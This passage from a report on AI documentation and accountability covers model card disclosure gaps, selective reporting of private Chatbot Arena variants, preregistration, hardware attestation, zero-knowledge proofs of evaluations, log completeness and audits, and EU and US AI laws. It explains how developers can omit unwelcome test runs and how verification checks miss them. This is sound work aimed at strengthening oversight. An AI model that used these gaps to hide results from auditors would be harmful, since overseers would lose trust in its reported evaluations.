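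Working conditions were even less well documented, with no evidence for 85% of the models. The StarCoder paper was one of the few to report pay, giving an hourly rate of $7.30 for the people who labelled its data.

Reading more documents also changed the apparent trend. The researchers compared successive releases in each family of models and counted changes in disclosure of at least three points on any aspect. Using the cards alone, they found 14 falls and 7 rises, which would suggest that publishers were becoming more secretive. When they included the other documents, they found 7 falls and 16 rises. All the rises that did not show up in the cards came from technical papers.

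OLMo's disclosure of emissions, by contrast, got worse. The technical reports for the first two generations gave figures, but the report for OLMo 3 did not. None of the four model cards mentioned emissions, so readers could have noticed the change only by following the references to the reports.

Even in this search, the researchers followed references for only one step, and some information was further away. The later OLMo cards, for instance, list only the data used in the final stages of training, while the main training data is listed on the base model's card. The software also missed the technical report for CodeGemma, a Google model, so some of the remaining 34% may be false gaps too.

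### Evidence about the wrong model

Following a model card's references can also credit it with evidence about a different model. The StarCoder2 paper gives emissions for the versions with 3 billion and 7 billion parameters and lists the figure for the 15-billion version as forthcoming. The card for the 15-billion version links to this paper, so that version received full marks for emissions based on the smaller versions' figures.

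The researchers found several other mismatches by hand. The cards for two older Qwen models link to code repositories that the publisher has since renamed and rewritten for Qwen3. The metadata for DeepSeek-Coder-V2 points to an earlier paper about a different model, and this error produced two of the 16 apparent rises in disclosure. The Code Llama card gives 65.3 tonnes of emissions for nine models, while the updated paper gives 228.55 tonnes for twelve. Both figures may be correct, but a matrix that recorded only "Code Llama emissions" would appear to contain a contradiction.

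Correcting the mismatches hardly changed the averages. For example, treating the wrong paper and the renamed repositories as unavailable lowered the mean for the publishers' own documents from 2.71 to 2.69. But someone looking up the emissions of one mismatched model would get an entirely wrong answer. An error involving a shared document can also affect several models. Of the 158 combinations that gained evidence from the publishers' own documents, 64 depended on eight documents that several models shared.

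A matrix for a published card therefore needs to record where the auditor looked and which version the evidence describes. For emissions, three of the models would have these entries:

| Model | In the card | In the linked paper | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2, 7 billion parameters | No figure | About 52 tonnes | Evidence in another document |
| StarCoder2, 15 billion parameters | No figure | Figures for two smaller versions | Evidence for the wrong version |
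| OLMo 3, 7 billion parameters | No figure | No figure | Gap remains |

Two of the researchers also independently scored 80 combinations of document and aspect to compare human scores with the LLM's. The two researchers gave exactly the same score in 79% of cases, and the LLM matched the human scores in 69%. Agreement was 0.87 between the two researchers and 0.80 between the LLM and the researchers, on a measure that penalises large disagreements more than small ones, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. In a larger sample of 230, weighted to represent the whole collection, the LLM gave the same score as people in 76% of cases.

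That agreement is good enough to trust the averages, but a single score could easily be wrong. The people answered the same five questions as the LLM, so their agreement does not show that these were the right questions. It also does not rule out mismatched versions. A person and an LLM could both correctly find an emissions figure in the StarCoder2 paper, even though the figure is for another model.

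### The missing experiment

None of this work shows that a matrix helps people notice omissions they would miss in ordinary prose. To test that, researchers would have to give some reviewers free text and others a matrix, then compare what each group found with a list of omissions known in advance. No published study appears to have done this. Khuu and colleagues had no comparison group and no list of what OpenAI had left out. *ES-Trace* compared small sets of documents with larger ones, and Reed and colleagues did not test whether readers without STREAM would have spotted the same problems.

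In the closest experiment so far, a small trial of DocML by Bhat and colleagues, links between a card's sections and the code did not help people correct planted errors. The errors were contradictions between the card and the code, such as a wrong setting, so the trial did not test whether people could find omissions.

One encouraging result was that three of the eight people assigned to the tool added information about ethics to the card, while none of the eight without it did. However, the tool also displayed the standard headings of a model card with a short explanation of each, and most of its users read them. The headings and explanations probably contributed more to the additions than the links did. One of the three also could not open the tool until near the end.

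A better experiment could use a card like the one for Juniper, the invented skin-lesion model. The researchers would remove two test results, two known limitations and two required topics, then ask reviewers to find what was missing. Reviewers with and without the matrix would need the same test log, fault reports and list of topics. If only those with the matrix saw the log, the experiment would measure the value of having a log. The researchers should also count false alarms, since many apparent gaps in real cards are information kept elsewhere, and record the time each group took, since building the matrix is most of the work.

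## Omissions by developers and checks from outside

Reviewers outside a company rarely have the test log that such an experiment would give them. They need it most when a developer deliberately omits a bad result. For example, the insurer's managers might have seen Harbour's score of 64% in Spanish and decided to mention only the English run on the card. Backward tracing would expose the omission only if the log still contained the Spanish run and someone outside the company could read it. A developer who controls the log can also delete a run, and deleting one made Juniper's record look better.

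### Twenty-seven private models

The best-documented case of selective reporting in AI comes from Chatbot Arena, a website that ranks language models by popular vote. A visitor types a prompt, sees answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. The site uses the votes to score each model, adjusting for the strength of its opponents.

The site also let companies test unreleased models under made-up names. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, sampled the site's votes from January to March 2025 and counted 27 such variants from Meta and 10 from Google. Meta had 43 when the site's separate leaderboard for images was included. Companies saw the scores of all their variants but did not have to publish them. According to the paper's conference abstract, which does not name Meta, the provider with 27 variants then made one model public, which ranked second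 on the leaderboard.

The highest of many scores tends to be too high, because each score is an estimate from a limited number of votes and the highest is probably due partly to luck. The researchers, several of whom worked at Cohere, a competing developer, tested this effect by submitting two identical copies of a Cohere model. One copy scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. Each score had a margin of error of roughly 22 points. If 27 identical models had 95% margins of that size, the highest score would on average be about 22 points too high.

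LMArena replied in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that its testing policy had been public since March 2024 and was open to every developer. It pointed out that the scores of the two identical copies were within each other's margins of error. It also objected to a simulation in *The Leaderboard Illusion* because the results depended on how widely the researchers had assumed the variants' scores would vary. The paper gives conflicting figures for that simulation, with a gain of about 100 points from 10 variants in one place and about 50 points from 20 in another. LMArena put the real gain at about 11 points after 50 private tests and 3,000 votes, and said it would shrink towards zero as new votes came in.

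The point about new votes is a good answer to the problem of luck. The point about margins of error is weaker, because a company that publishes only its best score is exploiting random variation between identical models. Some of the gain may also be real, since one variant can be better than another, and LMArena considers helping companies find their best model a benefit of the site. But a reader who sees a model in second place still doesn't know how many other variants the company tried.

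A full run log would have had a row for each variant, with the date, the number of votes, the score and a hash of the weights. Readers could have seen whether the published score was typical or far above the rest, and Meta's share of runs reported would have been about 1 in 27. Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, later told the Financial Times that the team had used different models for different benchmarks and that the results for Llama 4 "were fudged a little bit", as The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do* reports. With a hash beside each score, anyone could have checked whether all the scores came from the same model.

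In this case, most of that log already existed outside Meta, on the leaderboard's computers, but Singh and colleagues could not see the private scores. They recommended that the site publish every score permanently and limit each company to perhaps three private variants at a time. The site's April 2026 policy, Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, still allows several private variants, sends their results only to the developer and lets the developer withdraw them. A model's score now counts as preliminary until the model has received enough votes after its release. Once a test of an already public model begins, nobody can stop it, and the site publishes the score.

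### Registering tests before running them

One remedy is for developers to register their tests in advance. For Juniper, this would take four steps:

1. Before testing, the developer writes down each planned test. For the claim about skin tones, the entry would name the Westport photographs, the hash of the model, the measure (the difference in melanomas detected) and the largest acceptable gap (5 percentage points).
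2. The developer deposits the plan with a registry that dates it and prevents later edits. If the plan is confidential, the developer can deposit it with a trusted third party or publish only its hash.
3. After testing, the developer reports a result for every entry and explains any test it abandoned.
4. Readers compare the register with the card. If the register lists a skin-tone test and the card has no result for it, they know that something is missing, even though they have never seen the log.

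Medicine has used registers for decades. Kaplan and Irvin (2015) examined 55 large trials of heart treatments and supplements funded by a US government institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, when registration became standard, 17 showed a significant benefit, compared with 2 of the 25 published later. Other practices changed over the same period, so registration may not explain the whole difference, but the drop is consistent with researchers having less freedom to choose which outcome to emphasise.

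AI developers have begun to receive similar advice. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), the reporting standard that Reed and colleagues applied, gives full credit on one criterion only if the report states whether the developer registered in advance which results would change its conclusion. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) recommends registering the kinds of harm, the failure rate the test should be able to detect, the sampling method and the decision rule. Reuel and colleagues would also ask whether a test's builders registered its design before building it.

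The obvious way to cheat is to run the test privately and register it only after seeing the result. *Instrument Effects in Language-Model Honesty Evaluation* (2026) describes a partial defence, in which each run's log automatically includes the exact version of the code and rules that produced it and whether anyone had made unsaved changes. This is evidence that the rules existed before that run, but it cannot rule out an earlier trial run that the researchers discarded.

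*Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) argues that cheap tests make registration more necessary, because people can keep changing the settings until they get the result they want, and readers will see only the final version. This responds to some researchers' doubt that registration makes sense when a test costs a dollar and takes 30 seconds. Chatbot Arena supports the paper's argument, since private tests there cost companies little and at least one company ran dozens.

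### Signing the record

Registration relies on the developer to report the results honestly. An attestation, a signed statement of how someone produced or tested a given file, can make some kinds of dishonesty much harder. *Attesting LLM Pipelines* (Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos, 2026) proposes signing claims about a model's data, code and tests and binding them to the hash of the model file, so that nobody could attach them to a different file without detection. A company that downloaded the model would run an automatic check and block or quarantine the file if the evidence was inadequate. The proposal has not yet produced any results.

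A signature shows who made a statement, but the statement could still be false. Researchers have therefore tried using hardware to certify how a test result was produced. Some processors have a sealed-off area whose contents even the machine's owner cannot read or change. In *Attestable Audits*, Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025) load a model into such an area, along with an auditor's test code and questions. The processor computes the hashes of all three, runs the test and signs a statement that binds the hashes to the result. The statement then goes into a public log. This process keeps the weights hidden from the auditor and the questions hidden from the developer. Users can later get proof that the model answering them is the one that was tested.

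The prototype ran on ordinary processors instead of the graphics chips (GPUs) that usually run language models. Processing 100,000 tokens cost $5.80, about 48 times the $0.12 it cost on a GPU without the protection. The researchers also had to compress the model to fit it into memory, and the compressed version scored 51.4% on a general-knowledge test, compared with 58.9% for the original. A signed result for the compressed model would therefore be weak evidence for a claim about the original.

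Newer GPUs have their own sealed-off areas, which greatly reduces the method's overhead. *PAL\*M* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026) used one to attest both tests and fine-tuning. A developer can chain the statements, so that one shows that a certain dataset produced a certain model and the next shows how that model scored.

*Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) describes software that, after each training step, adds a signed fingerprint of the data and weights to a record that nobody can alter unnoticed. It also repeats about 1% of the steps, chosen at random, to check that they give the recorded result. An auditor can then ask whether a particular item was in the training data. For Juniper, a record like this could show whether any Westport photographs had leaked from the test set into training.

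All these hardware methods require trust in the company that made the chip or the software that does the signing. A zero-knowledge proof relies on mathematics instead. It convinces an auditor that a computation gave a certain result without revealing the private data in it, such as the weights. In *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026), the developer first publishes a fingerprint that commits it to one set of weights. The auditor then chooses the test questions, and the developer proves how the committed model did on them. This keeps the developer from picking a flattering test or training the model to pass the one it is given.

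| System | What it can prove | Largest model tested | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schnabl and colleagues | A certain model got a certain result on a certain test | 8 billion parameters, compressed | About 48 times the price of ordinary GPU use |
| Chantasantitam and colleagues | Which data and settings produced a model, and how it scored | 8 billion | About 1–11% more time for one common test, on a machine that already had the protection |
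| Liu and Sharma | Whether certain data went into training | 2 billion | Up to 19% more time and 11% more memory |
| Liang, Guo and colleagues | How a committed model did on questions chosen afterwards | 13 billion | 131 seconds for the main operations on a 512-token text |

Generating proofs is still too slow for most large tests. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) reports that proving a single pass of 2,048 tokens through a 13-billion-parameter model takes almost 15 minutes, and that proving one step of fine-tuning takes about 1,000 times as long as the step itself. Checking a finished proof usually takes a few seconds at most.

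### Runs outside the record

If Juniper's developer had run the skin-tone test in a sealed-off processor, the result of 78% on darker skin would have carried a valid signature. The developer could still have left that result out and published only the signed results of the other runs, and the card would have been just as misleading even though every signature was genuine. A company could likewise get signed scores for 27 variants and release only one.

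Numbering a log's entries and linking each to the one before would expose the removal of a run from the middle. But the last few entries could still be missing from the copy an auditor receives, or the developer could run an unwelcome test on a computer that does not write to the log. *Five Primitives for Governing Autonomous AI Agents at Runtime* (2026) therefore treats a log's authenticity and its completeness as separate claims. Each exported log should state the period it covers and whether it is complete for that period. If the software cannot determine this, it should mark the log as incomplete.

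A developer needs a complete record of its activity to prove that it did not do something. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes how a developer might prove that it had not secretly trained a very large model. It would provide verified records of all the work its chips had done and show that the total matched the capacity of its data centres. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) argues that this leaves too little unexplained chip time for a violation.

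Accounting for chip time can reveal unreported training runs that occupy thousands of chips for weeks, but tests are far too small to detect this way. Chantasantitam and colleagues took about eight minutes on one GPU to run a 57-subject test on an 8-billion-parameter model. If a data centre with 1,000 such GPUs could account for 99% of their time, the remaining 1% would be 240 GPU-hours a day, enough to run that test 1,800 times.

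### Reviewers with access to the log

A signature can't show that a log is complete, so an independent reviewer has to look for signs that it isn't. The reviewer would first get direct access to the experiment-tracking software, because an exported file might omit runs. They would then look for missing run numbers, compare the log with bills for computing time and outside testing, and ask staff about tests they remember. Finally, they would trace from the runs to the card.

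Reviewers can find omissions without tracing every run. Suppose a log contains 500 runs, and the developer has improperly left 10 of them out of the card. A reviewer who checked 50 runs at random would have about a 65% chance of finding at least one of the 10. The reviewer must choose the sample, because a developer who chose it could keep all 10 out of it.

Some proposals for reviewing AI research would not reveal omitted results. *Position: Let's Strengthen Verifiability If We Can't Enforce Reproducibility* (2026) suggests that authors submit their experiment logs with each paper, so reviewers can check that the reported numbers came from real runs. This check, a form of forward tracing, would catch an invented score. But authors would supply logs only for the experiments behind their claims, so reviewers would not learn about an experiment that contradicted a claim.

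DO-178C's requirement for independence is also limited, because the person who checks the work can belong to the same company as its author. The rule therefore protects mainly against honest mistakes, which people tend to overlook in their own work. A colleague who checked Juniper's card might notice that it left out the skin-tone result, but would have the same employer and the same reasons to keep quiet.

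In aviation, an outside authority can also refuse to approve the product. But the FAA never learned of Boeing's alarming MCAS simulator result. Even a regulator with the power to inspect everything can miss such a result if it doesn't know to ask for it.

Most fields have no comparable approval process for AI, but some outside bodies, such as the research organisation METR and the UK AI Security Institute, test models before release. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* argues that only independent evaluation can deal with the conflict of interest when developers assess themselves. It proposes that evaluators also judge whether a test was large and varied enough to support the developer's claim. An outside evaluator has a complete log of the tests it runs, but it can see the tests the developer ran alone only if the developer gives it access.

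### What the law requires

No AI law in the European Union, California, New York or Illinois appears to require a developer to link each claim in a model card to its evidence. Several of these laws do require some of the material needed to make such links.

The EU's AI Act comes closest. For high-risk systems, which include many medical devices, Article 11 requires technical documentation before the product goes on sale. According to *TechOps* (Lucaj, Loosley and colleagues, 2025), this must cover the system's purpose, design, data, testing, performance, risk management and monitoring after release. Annex IV also requires test logs and test reports dated and signed by the responsible people. An inspector could use these to trace backward from Juniper's runs to its card, but the Act does not require the developer to do so, and the public does not see the file. The EU has postponed the duties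 for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

Lucaj and colleagues offer templates for this documentation, with separate ones for the data, the model and the application. Each document refers to the documents it depends on, and each version stays unchanged so that people can reconstruct past results. These references would help an auditor find the evidence, but they connect whole documents rather than individual claims.

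The AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots. Their developers must describe how they trained and tested the model, including evaluation results, and give this description to the EU's AI Office if it asks. If developers of the most capable models sign a voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, they must also send the AI Office a report on each of these models explaining why they consider the risks acceptable. The report must include at least five randomly chosen examples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. Random selection makes it harder to show only flattering examples, but it does not reveal evaluations that the developer left out.

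The American state laws focus on catastrophic risks from the largest developers. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires these developers to publish a safety framework and, with each new frontier model, a report that summarises their assessments of catastrophic risk and the role of outside evaluators. It also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about such risks. That rule might cover a developer that left out an alarming biology result, but it would not cover a false claim about skin tones. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also requires developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety frameworks, and gives them 72 hours to report a critical safety incident (The Paypers, *New York RAISE Act*, 2026).

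Illinois's SB 315 will be the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). Auditors will be able to detect more omissions if they can read the full log of runs, not only the documents that the developer prepares for them. Most models on Hugging Face would fall outside all three state laws, as would a small insurer's model like Harbour.

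### Secrecy, cost and links for show

Developers have legitimate reasons to keep parts of a matrix private. A full run log could reveal what data a company bought, which methods failed and what it plans to release next. Publishing a test's questions can also ruin the test, because later models may train on them. The questions and answers might also be dangerous if the test measures whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon.

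These are good reasons to limit who sees the full matrix, but they do not justify hiding that a test took place. The developer could give auditors the full version and publish a shorter one. For three of Juniper's claims, the public version might look like this:

| Claim | Status | Runs linked in the full matrix | Runs reported in the card |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detects more than 90% of melanomas in the Westport photographs | Supported, with a known limit | 3 | 3 |
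| Works with phone photographs | Supported, with a limit the card omits | 3 | 2 |
| Equally accurate on all skin tones | Contradicted | 1 | 0 |

The table reveals nothing about Juniper's methods or patients, but it would make it very hard for the company to leave the skin-tone claim in the card. The auditor should sign the status and the counts, and the developer should publish a hash of the full matrix so that a regulator or court could later check that nobody had changed it. One precedent is SB 53, which lets developers remove trade secrets and security details from what they publish, but requires them to describe what kind of information they removed and why, and to keep the original for five years.

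Cost is a more serious objection for small developers. A company with a single model might have to pay an auditor almost as much as a company with ten. Small developers could concentrate on the claims that could do the most harm if false. Juniper's developer might pay for signed runs and an outside review of the claims about melanomas and skin tones, and use an ordinary spreadsheet for the claim about blurred images. The hardware methods are also becoming cheap enough that the main expense may be people's time.

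Requiring every poor result to appear in the card could also discourage testing, because a developer might avoid any test it expected to fail. Singh and colleagues accept that companies have good reasons to test unfinished models in private. A developer could therefore label these tests exploratory and report only their number, but it would have to register and report every test of the version it released. A list of required topics would also help, because a developer that avoided testing on darker skin would leave a visible gap in the card.

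Developers might add links just to satisfy an auditor, as many teams in aviation and medicine do. Auditors could discourage this by choosing some links at random, reading the evidence and repeating a few of the tests. They would also need to publish how many of the links they checked were wrong, since readers have little reason to trust a matrix with 500 links and no error rate.
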